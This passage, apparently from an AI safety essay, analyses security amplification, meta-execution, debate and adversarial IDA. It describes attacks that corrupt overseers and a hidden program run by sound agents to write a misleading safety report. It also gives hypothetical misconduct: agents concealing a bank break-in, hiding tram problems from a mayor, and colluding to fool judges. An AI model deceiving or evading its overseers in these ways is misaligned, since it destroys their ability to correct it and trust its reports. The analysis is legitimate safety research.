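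1. The first agent sees only the question "What is the meaning of the sentence with words [A]?" It doesn't open [A]. It considers every way of dividing the list of words in two and asks other agents about the parts.
2. One division produces [B], which contains "The tram", and [C], which contains "crosses two rivers". The agent responsible for [C] doesn't open it either, but divides it again.
3. Eventually the parts are single words. One agent sees the word "rivers" and describes its meaning in a message, [R]. Other agents do the same for the remaining words.
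4. An agent that combines the parts sees something like "an action [X] done to [N] things of the kind [R]" and judges whether this makes sense. It knows how the phrase is built but not what it is about.
5. The first agent receives "the claim that [T] does [X] to [Q]". To find out whether the tram needs bridges, it asks another agent what [X] usually requires. That agent may open a pointer or two, but it never sees the original words together.

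In a 2018 discussion, Christiano sketched this procedure for a 20-word sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. The sentence has a second, subtler reading, and he conceded that the agents would have to go much deeper to find it.

The procedure also requires a lot of computation in its plain form. If the agents try every division of every phrase, a 20-word sentence leads to 3¹⁹ questions about phrases, or about 1.2 billion. The sentence contains only 210 different phrases, so storing the answers would save nearly all of the work. Distillation also helps, because once a model has learned to handle short phrases securely, the next round can start from those. The system might divide a long message into sentences in one round and sentences into words in another.

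Most agents in such a system read text that other agents wrote. The writers try to avoid anything that would make a reader misbehave, so an attacker has to overcome their efforts as well as find a weakness. Messages and agents also never change. After an agent answers a question, the system keeps its earlier version alongside the one that remembers the exchange. If a message corrupts an agent and its parent notices, the parent can go back to the version that hadn't read the message.

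### What could an attacker still try?

Christiano tested the idea on three imaginary weaknesses. In the first, an agent fails whenever it reads, or even thinks of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". The system can't rely on finding and banning the phrase, because it has to withstand attackers who are smarter than its agents. But under meta-execution, no agent needs to read the phrase, because one agent handles a negation, another an activity, and a third the name of a game.

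The agents might still write the phrase themselves when they discuss the sentence. Christiano suggests that they vary their wording at random. If they have ten good ways to express each of three parts, they will choose any particular combination one time in a thousand. The attacker would then have to create a situation in which the agents are likely to produce the phrase despite their random choices. The agents could still produce it by chance, but a majority vote among three independent groups could reduce the failure rate from one in a thousand to about three in a million. Christiano thinks an agent that fails on a common phrase such as "one more" wasn't secure enough to start with.

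The second weakness is that some arguments convince people more than they should. Splitting such an argument into words doesn't protect the agents, because someone eventually has to judge whether the conclusion follows. The agents would have to judge this more abstractly, by asking questions such as "Does [X] follow from [A] and [B]?" and then looking at the resulting list of steps.

Suppose an argument convinces an agent that a tram tunnel will cost nothing. If one step looks right but is faulty, the system can divide that step further. But the list of steps may itself be misleading. An attacker could construct an argument that convinces the agent both initially and when it reviews an outline of its own reasoning, then an outline of that review. This would be a fixed point, an argument that stays convincing at every level of abstraction. Finding one such argument would be enough to attack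 the system, however many rounds it went through.

Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example. He also wasn't sure that such an argument would count as an attack, because an agent that fully understands why it was convinced, and still approves, seems to have been convinced for good reasons. This reply is reasonable if the agent's standards are sound, but an agent may have learned to trust any estimate that comes with a detailed breakdown. It would then accept a false estimate, review its reasoning by the same standard, and approve. Christiano thought it much more likely that meta-execution would fail earlier, because the agents couldn't judge arguments in this abstract way at all.

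The third weakness is a faulty intuition. People can answer some questions within twenty seconds without being able to say how, and a few of these answers may be badly wrong. Christiano gives the example of someone who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture. The system can't divide the intuition any further, but it can work around it:

- it can ask the same question with many details changed at random;
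- other agents can look for reasons why intuition might be unreliable in this case;
- it can compare the answer with answers to similar questions;
- it can treat the reaction as one piece of evidence, so that a single alarming thought experiment doesn't settle the matter.

These measures work well against an intuition that fails only under a particular wording, but they do little against one that fails in the same direction every time. Christiano doubts that we could call such an intuition a weakness if it passes every test, but the tests rely on the same agents' judgement, so passing them is weaker evidence than he suggests.

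### How complex is a question?

Christiano also sketched a more formal argument. He imagines a person who picks questions at random in whatever ways occur to them, for example by typing random characters or asking about something from their own life. Half of the time, the person first picks a question and then picks one of the subquestions that would come up in answering it. If μ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, the complexity of Q is

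k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

Base-2 logarithms give complexity in bits. A question that comes up once in a thousand draws has a complexity of about 10 bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of draws needed to find a question.

Suppose the simplest attack on one agent has a complexity of 30 bits, and splitting a question always produces parts that are at least 5 bits simpler. A group of agents can then safely handle any question below 35 bits, because its members only see parts below 30. A group made of such groups can handle questions below 40 bits. Each round of grouping makes the simplest attack 32 times as hard to find by random search, and security amplification needs this kind of multiplication.

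A part is simpler than the question it came from if it could have come from many other questions. For example, "When did [A] happen?" could come up while answering "Was [A] a cause of the Great Depression?" or "Was [A] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" If every question has N subquestions, the random process takes a given parent question and picks this part with probability 1/(2N). Adding up all possible parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on gives

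μ(Q′) ≥ [μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …] / 2N,

where Q′ is the part. With 16 subquestions, 2N is 32. The part is therefore simpler than its parent if all possible parents together are more than 32 times as probable as the actual one. Someone who saw only the part would then have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the parent. Since 32 is 2⁵, each part has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original question.

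If there are 1,024 equally likely parents, the part is at least 5 bits simpler than each of them. If there are only four, the formula allows the part to be up to 3 bits more complex than its parent. In a ten-way split, like the ones in the transit example, each part must leave out about 4.3 bits.

Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition and hoped someone would find a better one. One gap is that some strange questions might lead only to subquestions that come from other strange questions, in which case splitting wouldn't make them simpler. He wanted a way of splitting questions that prevents this by making the links from any small set of questions lead mostly outside the set.

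The measure also assumes an attacker who searches blindly. The opponent that beat KataGo learned by playing against the program, which is far more efficient than trying moves at random. An attack of 100 bits would take about 10³⁰ random draws to find, but an attacker who can study the model might need far fewer. The claim that attacks on the whole group become too hard to find therefore depends on how the attacker searches, unlike the argument that agents only see safe parts.

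### How many questions are safe to show a person?

The splitting has to stop somewhere, and every question too simple to split has to be safe. Christiano considered a thoughtful AI researcher who has heard about every kind of attack anyone can think of. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) would contain no attack on such a person, and fairly unsafe assuming this for numbers like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

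People could test the lower figure. Someone who tries a question every 30 seconds during working hours can try about 200,000 a year, so ten people could try 2 million. Christiano guessed that a little deliberate searching would turn up attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. If so, ten people would find as many attacks in a year as random sampling would find in 20 million to 2 billion questions.

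If 100 million random questions contained no attack, the 3/n rule would put the total probability of attacks below about 3 in 100 million, and the simplest attack would have a complexity of at least 25 bits. As before, this holds only if the testers recognise a failure. That is a particular problem here because the testers are also the targets, and someone convinced by a bad argument may report that it was a good one.

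To show how little an agent could read under these limits, William Saunders converted them into text and images in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*:

| Kind of input | With 10⁸ possible inputs | With 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
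| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |

"The tram crosses two rivers" fits easily within the lower limit if the system only has to allow for typical English. But an attacker can write any sequence of words, and there are 10²⁰ five-word sequences from a vocabulary of 10,000. If the system has to allow for all of them, an agent under the lower limit can read only two words at a time.

### Low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth oversight

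Saunders uses the term "low-bandwidth overseer" for an overseer who accepts only such a limited set of inputs. This overseer can pass on other material through pointers but never reads it. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day for a task, reads as much of the material as time allows, and sees the results of subtasks.

Corruption spreads easily among high-bandwidth overseers. A corrupted copy can put the harmful passage in its answer, which may corrupt whoever reads it. Among low-bandwidth overseers, the passage wouldn't fit into any input that an agent accepts. A corrupted copy could still return a false cost estimate, but it couldn't corrupt its parent if the testers were right that the accepted inputs are safe. In the tree calculation, bad answers would still be passed up the tree, but the agents that check them wouldn't be corrupted by them.

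Because the set of inputs is finite, someone could record the person's response to each one and replace the person with the resulting table. Saunders points out that anyone who doubts that any number of lookups in this table could accomplish a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could. At Christiano's estimate of 200,000 questions a year, recording responses to a billion questions would take 5,000 person-years, which a large organisation could manage.

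Christiano finds the table attractive because, if it contains all the reasoning steps the system needs, researchers could study this small core directly. That would make the system much easier to analyse and verify. He thought that if amplification works well, there was about a 50% chance that it would use an explicit core that people understand rather than a messier one learned from people.

According to Saunders, people may judge the scheme too favourably if they confuse high-bandwidth oversight with low-bandwidth oversight. High-bandwidth oversight is easier to imagine and seems to avoid some hard philosophical problems, because a competent person can use common sense. But Christiano's view that the approach could work is mainly about low-bandwidth oversight. Someone who finds high-bandwidth oversight plausible and counts Christiano's optimism as extra support is combining evidence about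 two different proposals. Saunders became more nervous about the approach once he understood this.

### What do agents lose when they see less?

Wei Dai, who discussed the proposal with Christiano at length, gave translation as an example of a skill that people can't divide into parts. A good translator has learned from many examples how French sentences correspond to English ones, but she can't list what she has learned and can only use it by translating whole sentences. If ten copies of her each see only two words of a sentence, none of them can use this knowledge.

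Christiano accepted that further splitting would make translation worse, and proposed to continue anyway. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and have to consult a dictionary. He called the result an impoverished overseer, able to answer only the billion most common questions. He hoped that enough of these overseers could still work out how to learn what they lacked from books, data and human experts.

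Christiano had some evidence that questions about images might be split this finely. In three rounds of an informal game, two players argued about what a picture showed and supported their claims with simpler ones. A player might say that the animal is a cat because its ears are pointed, then that two lines meet at a certain angle. If the players still disagreed, a judge could look at one pixel. Christiano thought the honest player could win quite easily, which suggests that agents could also work upwards from pixels to a description.

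A commenter replied that this works only for differences that people can explain. Most people can tell two similar faces apart without knowing how, so an honest player might have no simpler claim to make. The game is therefore evidence that tasks such as recognising a cat can be split, but it gives little evidence about translation.

A tree of people who each see very little also has trouble learning from mistakes. When a customer complains about a bad translation, training can adjust all of a neural network's weights slightly to make the error less likely. In the tree, it isn't clear which of perhaps a billion steps should change. Christiano would leave the tree as it is and add the bad translation to the data that the agents consult. But if the error happened because linguistics lacks some concept, the agents would have to invent that concept before they could use the complaint.

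### Can an agent learn to be corrigible in small pieces?

Wei Dai's more serious criticism applies the translation example to corrigibility itself. It won the top prize of $5,000 when Christiano offered money for criticisms of his approach in 2018. (Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an argument that security amplification is harder than it looks, and Saunders won $2,000 for his explanation.)

Wei Dai noticed that when he wants to be helpful, he forms a picture of the other person from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to work out what they mean. Then he looks for a course of action that satisfies the request, respects the person's values and, above all, leaves them in control. Much of this rests on knowledge and judgement that he can't put into words. A person who sees only two words of a request can't use that knowledge and judgement, so a system made of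 such people would take instructions too literally and often wouldn't notice when a sentence is ambiguous.

The system could try to learn these things from people outside it, as Christiano suggested for translation. But Wei Dai argued that this brings the original problem back. If the system shows an outside expert a lot of material, it may corrupt the expert and then learn a corrupted idea of what it means to be helpful. If it shows the expert only small pieces, the expert can't use the knowledge the system is trying to learn. He concluded there was no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

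Part of the disagreement was about what "corrigible" means. Wei Dai had assumed that a corrigible agent must understand its user about as well as a person would. Christiano meant something less demanding. Suppose someone asks an AI system to make money, and it secretly breaks into a bank because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano would call this a failure of competence. He would call the system incorrigible if it kept the break-in secret because it knew that the user would stop it.

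An impoverished overseer might be corrigible in this narrower sense, since it only has to avoid certain kinds of behaviour. Christiano's plan requires a core that never starts to resist correction as the system grows, and that gradually gets better at understanding people. He called Wei Dai's criticism reasonable but not decisive. The narrower definition weakens this criticism, but a system that breaks into banks by mistake isn't yet useful, and it still has to learn from outsiders what people want. Christiano acknowledged a trade-off between the benefits and risks of using outside knowledge. His method moves that problem out of the agent's training but doesn't solve it.

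Wei Dai also asked why the scheme should use people at all if each one follows instructions for a tiny task, since a programmer could turn clear enough instructions into an ordinary program. Christiano gave two reasons to keep the scheme. Amplification can turn a procedure that is far too slow to run into a fast model, whether people or programs carry out the steps. People can also respond to small inputs in more varied ways than hand-written rules allow. For example, a person can suggest plausible meanings of a word without a programmer first having to compile a dictionary.

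### Could a system use both kinds of oversight?

In the discussion of Saunders's post, one commenter suggested first building a high-bandwidth system and asking it to design the core for a low-bandwidth one. The high-bandwidth system would only have to do this one job, and people could then examine the design it produced. Another commenter objected that a corrupted system might hide a harmful input in the design, which would corrupt the people who examined it.

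The reply was that the first system could perhaps be small enough to avoid corruption. It might need 10¹⁵ agents to produce the design, while doing all the later work with high-bandwidth agents would take 10²⁰. If each agent had a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of becoming corrupted, the smaller system would have about a 1% chance of containing any corrupted agent, while the larger one would contain about a thousand on average. This works only if producing the design takes much less work than the tasks it will be used for, and nobody knows whether it does.

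Saunders mentioned another possibility that Christiano left open, in which developers keep the high-bandwidth overseer and train the distilled model directly to behave acceptably even on its worst inputs. The model could then be more secure than the overseer that trained it. Saunders also thought high-bandwidth oversight might be enough for a limited time and limited tasks while researchers prepared something better, especially if they could tell how far it could safely be scaled up.

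### Why meta-execution is not enough on its own

Christiano proposed security amplification in October 2016. When he republished the post in 2019, it included a note saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that meta-execution now clearly couldn't work on its own. The note gives no reasons, but his exchanges with critics in 2018 suggest a likely one: some useful knowledge can't be reached by splitting a question into parts, because that knowledge has no parts that anyone can understand.

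His clearest example is a random circuit with 20 logic gates inside a sealed box. Someone who can only feed in signals and observe what comes out will eventually have to guess how the circuit works and check the guess. Dividing the question among more agents doesn't remove this need. Wei Dai gave a more practical example. A neural network may learn to predict a property of a molecule directly from measurements, while a tree of agents would apparently have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics, after inventing quantum mechanics if they didn't already know it.

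Christiano replied that the agents should find whatever pattern the neural network uses, even if nobody can explain why it works. But finding such patterns takes trial and error. He called searching for trees of agents that perform well "scary business" because it brings back the usual problems of machine learning. A pattern found this way could include a harmful tendency. The agents couldn't check the pattern piece by piece, so the overseer would need another way to establish that it is safe.

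A developer who refused to use such patterns would avoid the problem but build a weaker system than competitors who accept them. Christiano couldn't refuse them because he wanted his method to match the performance of ordinary machine learning. Meta-execution might still protect the parts of a task that people can explain.

### Has anyone tried it?

Christiano wrote software for meta-execution that lets a person play the agent. He also tried the method in dwimmer, a project to automate some programming. The experience made him more optimistic about his claims, although he wasn't sure the method was a practical way to automate programming in the short term.

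He proposed two further experiments with people. One would compare the decisions people make abstractly, through meta-execution, with those they make by reading the material directly. The other would test whether people can make good decisions through meta-execution without ever encountering a chosen simple idea, even when someone designs the inputs to make them think of it.

The second experiment would be easy to adapt to language models. Researchers could train a model to misbehave whenever it reads a certain phrase, hide the phrase in a set of documents, and count how often any copy of the model reads or writes it. They could also measure how much worse the answers become as each copy sees less. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

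Some existing systems use parts of the idea. MAKER showed each copy of the model only what it needed for a single move of the Hanoi puzzle, but nobody was trying to attack it. Some defences against prompt injection are closer to the idea. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in a web page or email take control of a model. To defend against this, one model plans the work and refers to the untrusted text only through placeholders, while a second model reads the text but can't take any actions. This protects the planning model but not the one that reads the text, whereas meta-execution is supposed to protect both.

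Interest in the original proposal has faded. A later commenter searched the forum LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution", found one passing reference in three years, and asked whether the problem had turned out to be unimportant or just too hard. The only person who replied thought the proposal amounted to building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and doubted that it would necessarily behave well.

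## Can the group go wrong when every subagent is sound?

Suppose developers found and removed every corrupted subagent in the tree. Each remaining agent would answer its own question honestly and correctly, and would pass any examination on its own. The composed system could still do harm, because its behaviour also depends on how the questions fit together. Yudkowsky and Christiano agree on this, but disagree about whether a scheme can avoid the problem and still become much more capable than its parts.

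### Clerks who run a machine

In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky draws a different conclusion from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined someone who speaks only English but follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, so that the room they sit in gives sensible replies in Chinese. Searle concluded that the room doesn't understand Chinese, because the person doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand Chinese, but that the person has no influence over what it says. They couldn't make it order a dish they like for dinner, for example.

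He argues that the same is true of good intentions. If many kind and honest clerks operate a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape according to a table of rules), their kindness has no effect on what the machine computes. Letting them write a different symbol when they see fit doesn't help, because an agent's good intentions apply only to things it understands, and none of the clerks knows which symbol would lead to a better result.

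Yudkowsky asked Christiano what a large composed system would look like in practice. By his account, Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He asked how such a system could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires calculus, if each agent starts the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He suspected that it could do so only if the agents blindly carried out a larger program that contained the understanding they lacked. In that case, the system's safety depends on whether that program is safe.

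Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of aligned parts is aligned. In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever earns the most approval. His plan is to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He accepted that sound agents can carry out harmful optimisation together, and that the scheme would then be "back to square one".

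This narrows the dispute to what Christiano describes as whether cognitive work can be decomposed. Sound agents can steer the invention of a new training method if people can split it into steps that someone understands, but if part of it works only as an opaque search or a learned pattern, the agents have to run something they can't judge. Christiano wanted to settle this with experiments on simple tasks where his and Yudkowsky's intuitions differed. Yudkowsky doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would ever invent the wheel. He was less worried about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, but such people would take too long to produce the training examples.

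Yudkowsky also gave a case in which amplification fails even though no part of it is malicious. A network plays Go slightly better when it runs for longer, so a developer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, and then repeats the process. The developer hopes the result will keep trying to win. But if the first network stops improving after a while, this loop has no way to check whether its successors are playing better or worse. AlphaGo avoids this because the rules of Go determine who won. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He thought that would be enough, because people eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

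### A program that no agent sees

Eric Langlois gave a more practical version of the clerks' argument in a comment on *Prize for probable problems*, the 2018 post in which Christiano asked for criticisms. As far as Langlois could tell, meta-execution, which shows each agent only small pieces of a task, is Turing complete, so the agents could carry out any computation given enough time. To simulate a Turing machine, one message can hold the contents of the tape and another the position of the head that reads and writes it.

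For example, suppose an annex to the planning document gives agents two rules for updating a row of digits. If the current cell holds 1, the agent writes 0 and moves one cell to the left. If the cell holds 0, the agent writes 1 and stops.

| Step | Message with the tape | Message with the head position | What the deciding agent sees | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 1 1 | cell 4 | 1 and the two rules | write 0, move left |
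| 2 | 1 0 1 0 | cell 3 | 1 and the two rules | write 0, move left |
| 3 | 1 0 0 0 | cell 2 | 0 and the two rules | write 1, stop |

The tape now reads 1 1 0 0, which is twelve in binary. The agents have added one to eleven, though none of them needed to know that they were adding. With more rules, a longer tape and a third message that records the current stage of the work, the same agents could give only correct answers and still run a program that writes a misleading safety report.

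Langlois acknowledged that a framework in which agents can run any program doesn't have to produce a system that runs whatever program it finds in a document. But he expected any system useful enough to answer general questions to do so, because computer systems acquire this ability very easily. Programmers have shown that mov, a processor instruction that copies data, is enough for any computation. In return-oriented programming, an attacker who can't add code to a program strings together fragments of its existing code. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of such cases, warns that almost any sufficiently complex system may allow general computation by accident unless its designers carefully prevent it.

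This is good evidence that the ability is hard to exclude. It is weaker evidence that an attacker could trigger it through a planning document, since the agents might refuse to follow rules with no stated purpose. But a useful system has to apply unfamiliar methods from documents, such as a new formula for tram fares, and the agent applying a rule may be too far down the tree to know where the rule came from. Limiting running time wouldn't help much either, since a harmful program can be short.

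The defences from the previous two sections don't stop this attack. Voting even makes the attack more reliable, because each copy answers correctly and the vote removes occasional errors that might have crashed the program. MAKER's success with the Hanoi puzzle shows that language models can reliably execute a very long procedure in tiny steps, and that procedure could just as easily be harmful.

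Christiano's complexity measure also fails to flag the attack. An enormous number of programs could produce the question "What do the rules say when the cell holds 1?", so it reveals almost nothing about the program. For that reason, the question counts as simple and looks safe.

William Saunders added that limiting agents to small inputs may make the whole system less secure. If developers accept that some inputs will make the agents run harmful programs, they have to hope the agents notice those inputs, and agents that see less are less likely to notice them.

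Christiano gave this objection one of his prizes, but his reply to Langlois, collected in *All of eric_langlois's Comments + Replies*, addresses a different point, about distillation. His closest answer is in his discussion with Wei Dai in the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, where he says that amplification could match ordinary reinforcement learning by running a huge search, and that the difficult problem is to do this "without introducing malign optimization". He would presumably say the same of Langlois's machine, that the agents must not run a computation unless they have grounds to think it is safe. He doesn't explain how agents that each see one symbol could tell whether a computation is safe.

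### Habits that spread

A group of sound agents can go wrong without anyone planting a program. Christiano named two ways in which a group of corrigible agents might not itself be corrigible, and said the list was probably incomplete.

The first is selection among patterns of behaviour. Suppose parents accept cost estimates more readily when they include precise figures. Agents that notice this will start to give precise figures, and agents that read their work will copy them. The habit spreads because it gets answers accepted, whether or not it makes them more accurate. Each agent may sincerely think it is good practice. Christiano worries that such selection could eventually favour patterns that pursue their own aims and resist correction.

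A commenter on a later paper about HCH thought that the most durable patterns would repair themselves. A flashing image that brainwashes people into copying it is fragile, because a slightly garbled copy may have no effect. A tendency that people already have will recover from small changes, so the patterns to worry about may look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human behaviour. Keeping messages short offers only limited protection because, as another commenter pointed out, a 280-character message only needs to get its reader to ask a question that continues the process, not convert the reader to a new worldview.

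*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) provides some evidence that interaction alone can change what a group settles on, even when no agent is corrupted. All the agents in its experiments run on the same language model and choose between two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent is told all the others' current opinions and states its own. When the opinions start evenly split, the group can show a clear natural preference. Interaction sometimes leads a group away from that preference, which the paper calls collective misalignment. However, the agents see everyone else's opinion, which they wouldn't in an amplification tree, and settling on the less usual opinion is very different from sabotage.

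Christiano thought reliability and security amplification could probably deal with such patterns, because both can work on whole groups as well as single agents. For instance, several groups could answer the same question and vote. This helps if a pattern takes hold in one group by chance, but not if parents everywhere prefer precise figures, because the same habit will then win in every group. He found the problem confusing and thought the main thing missing was a way to analyse it. In a later post on universality and consequentialism within HCH, he treated malicious patterns as an exotic way for the tree to fail.

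### Harmful plans from harmless questions

The second source is optimisation that the agents assemble by accident. In Christiano's example, one agent asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. Another then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question is harmless on its own, but together they produce a system that optimises for a fixed description of the user's values and no longer needs the user.

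If the description says the mayor wants as many people as possible to use the trams, the best plan by that standard might include hiding early problems from her, since a worried mayor could cancel the line. An agent comparing two press releases by their effect on ridership can answer accurately without realising that one of them deceives the mayor. The description might also be slightly wrong, and a system that only optimises for it has no reason to check with her.

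Langlois described a similar problem. An easy way to make a group more capable is to have it search through many plans, asking what each would lead to and how good that outcome is. This fails if the agents misjudge some outcomes. Suppose one plan in ten thousand has a flaw that makes it look better than every sound plan. A group that compares ten plans will pick a flawed one about 0.1% of the time, while a group that compares 100,000 will almost always pick one. The agents are uncorrupted and judge equally well in both cases, but the larger search is more likely to include a plan they misjudge.

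Christiano accepted that common sense won't prevent this. The person who splits the questions has to know which kinds of optimisation make a system resist correction, and avoid them. He thought an extremely cautious person might conceivably manage it today, but mainly expected success to come from better theory. Langlois doubted that the necessary rules would be any easier to write down for amplification than for an ordinary computer program, in which case the scheme offers no advantage.

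The most direct test with current systems is *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. Some teams acted as a consultancy that proposed business solutions, and others built software. The teams were better at achieving business goals but followed their ethical specifications less well. One reason, close to what Yudkowsky predicted, was that subagents concentrated on narrow parts of the problem and dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole job. The other was that aligned agents failed to correct misaligned ones, so the experiments don't isolate the case in which every part is sound. Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default", which leaves open whether splitting the work more carefully could preserve it.

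A critic of the same paper on HCH argued that a person who would never mislead anyone in daily life might do so if they commanded a billion copies of themselves and saw a disaster that nobody else could prevent. A perfect HCH built from that person would behave the same way. If it knew that printing "42" would save the world, it would print "42" when asked for the capital of France. Users couldn't rely on such a system to do as they asked, even if one could call it well-intentioned.

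### Small errors that voting preserves

Luca Rade argued in the comments on *Prize for probable problems* that the scheme would fail even under very favourable assumptions. He granted that the human overseers always behave corrigibly, that voting and security amplification work as intended, that the agents never conspire, and that developers have solved informed oversight and can prevent sudden betrayals. He then described five problems that he thought would together stop the training from producing a corrigible agent:

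- experts would need years to supply enough examples;
- the model sees what the person does but not the memories behind it, so it may learn the wrong reason (a planner rejects a route because she remembers a flood, and the model concludes that the route was too long);
- it therefore learns corrigible behaviour without the underlying concept, which leaves small errors that no agent can detect;
- thousands of copies carry these errors into the next round, where they multiply;
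- rules of thumb that once led to safe behaviour stop working as the world changes.

Rade compares the result to a random walk. Voting keeps each model close to the previous one, but the previous one has already moved slightly away from the original idea of corrigibility. If every round adds an error of the same size, the distance after 100 rounds is typically ten times the size of one error when the directions are random, and 100 times when the errors all point the same way.

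The argument assumes that nothing corrects the models' drift. If corrigible agents tend to become more corrigible, as Christiano expects, even a weak tendency would limit the drift considerably. If each round undid a tenth of the accumulated drift, random errors would typically level off at a total of about 2.3 times the size of a single error. Rade's reason for thinking no agent could detect the errors is also questionable. He says informed oversight wouldn't help because the human is no more powerful than the subagents, but in Christiano's scheme the overseer is the human together with many subagents. The loss of the person's reasons is harder to dismiss. Christiano considers it a problem for machine learning in general. Rade replies that people do learn how a colleague makes decisions without access to the colleague's memories, perhaps because they can ask.

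### What cleaning the parts leaves undone

Removing every corrupted subagent still helps a lot, since the remaining agents will honestly report anything they notice. But each agent may see too little to notice a problem. An agent that sees only one symbol and two rules can't object to the program, and an agent comparing two press releases can't object to a deception it doesn't know about.

Telling each agent what its answer is for would make it easier for the agent to recognise a bad plan, but an agent that sees more is also easier for an attacker to corrupt. This remedy therefore works against security amplification, in which the information a subquestion has to leave out may be exactly what would reveal a harmful purpose.

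A scheme could have some agents answer small questions and others look at how the answers fit together. The second group would have to read much more, so an attacker would presumably target them. Developers would also have to test the composed system separately, as Shen and colleagues recommend for teams of agents, because examining subagents one at a time can't reveal a plan that exists only in how their answers combine.

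## Can subagents be made to expose each other's bad answers?

An overseer who can't read every answer in the tree could reward one agent for finding mistakes in another's work. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training agents through a game in which two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then decides which of them was more truthful and helpful. The game is zero-sum, so if one agent gives a false cost estimate that a busy overseer might miss, the other gains by exposing it.

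In an amplification tree, the opponent can also tell the judge where to look. Suppose an agent claims that a tram line will cost €400 million and supports this with ten subanswers, each of which rests on ten more, for a total of 111 answers. The opponent objects to the subanswer that puts the bridges at €20 million. The agent shows the ten answers behind that figure, and the opponent objects to the one that says the line crosses a single river. The judge looks at a map and sees that it crosses two. The judge needs to examine only three answers because the opponent shows which ones to check, whereas an overseer reading random paths has no such guidance. In the HCH tree of 1.1 billion answers, the judge would follow a single path and examine ten.

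Short paths also help when the whole tree is too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an AI system may reach an answer through a short computation whose human-readable version is far too long for the system to produce. A debate would only need to spell out the disputed part of that version.

### What the method needs

The critic has to find the flaw, and the judge has to recognise it. If the critic picks the right branch 90% of the time at each level, and the judge recognises the flaw at the bottom of the tree 90% of the time, they catch a bad answer 73% of the time in the small tree and 35% of the time in the HCH tree.

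Even a 35% detection rate may be enough for training. If an undetected bad answer earns one point, a two-point penalty for getting caught makes bad answers lose points on average. If the critic can only guess, detection in the small tree falls to at most 1%, and the penalty has to exceed 99 points. Penalties of that size would also heavily penalize an honest agent whenever a judge wrongly sided with the critic.

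The final answer may also be wrong even if every subanswer is correct. For example, all ten cost figures can be right while the list leaves out the bridges. The critic then has no false subanswer to point to, so the rules have to let it challenge the step that combines the subanswers.

Finally, the critic must not share the fault or cooperate with the agent it criticises. Shared errors weaken criticism just as they weaken voting. Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that debate gives an accurate signal, even in theory, only if both agents try as hard as they can to win. Agents that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to start with models that aren't misaligned enough to do so. Zero-sum rewards discourage collusion because one of the two agents always loses by it, but an agent that cares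 about something beyond the game might accept that loss.

### A critic inside the amplification loop

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019), in *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, worked out how to add a critic to iterated amplification. To keep the description simple, he lets each question split into only two parts:

1. A person receives a question and either answers it or writes two subquestions.
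2. The critic predicts how good the model's answer to each subquestion would be.
3. The procedure opens the subquestion with the worse prediction and starts again from step 1. For the other subquestion, it uses the model's answer as it stands.
4. The person combines the two answers, or asks two more subquestions.
5. The model trains to match the person's answers, and the critic trains to predict how far off the model was.

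The procedure adds random noise to the critic's predictions, so it sometimes opens an answer that the critic rated highly. Without this noise, the critic would never learn about faults it had overlooked.

Hubinger's main aim was to save human effort by sending people the questions where the model is weakest. He also hoped that the critic would make errors easier to find afterwards. In a tree with two-way splits and 1,023 answers, a perfect critic would lead an overseer through ten answers to an error. Unlike a debater, this critic only predicts that something is wrong and doesn't have to explain what, so the person still has to recognise the error without help.

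One commenter thought that the proposal had too many separate stages and that people should review neither, one or both of the subquestions, depending on the critic's confidence. Hubinger agreed that some stages could merge, but wanted to keep a distillation step because it allows extra training without more human answers. The commenter's version would probably use people's time better. But it would also make any fault that the critic shares with the model more dangerous, because a person may see neither answer if the critic is confident about both, whereas Hubinger's amplification step always shows them one.

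Hubinger said that this was not a plan for building an aligned general AI, and described three ways it could fail. First, the model or the critic could become much stronger than the other, which he suggested evening out by letting each consult the other. Second, if both had goals that differed from their training objectives, they could cooperate to make it arbitrarily unlikely that a person would see a particular question. Third, even without cooperation, the critic might know there was an error but be unable to locate it. He left the last two problems open.

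### Human judges who see one step

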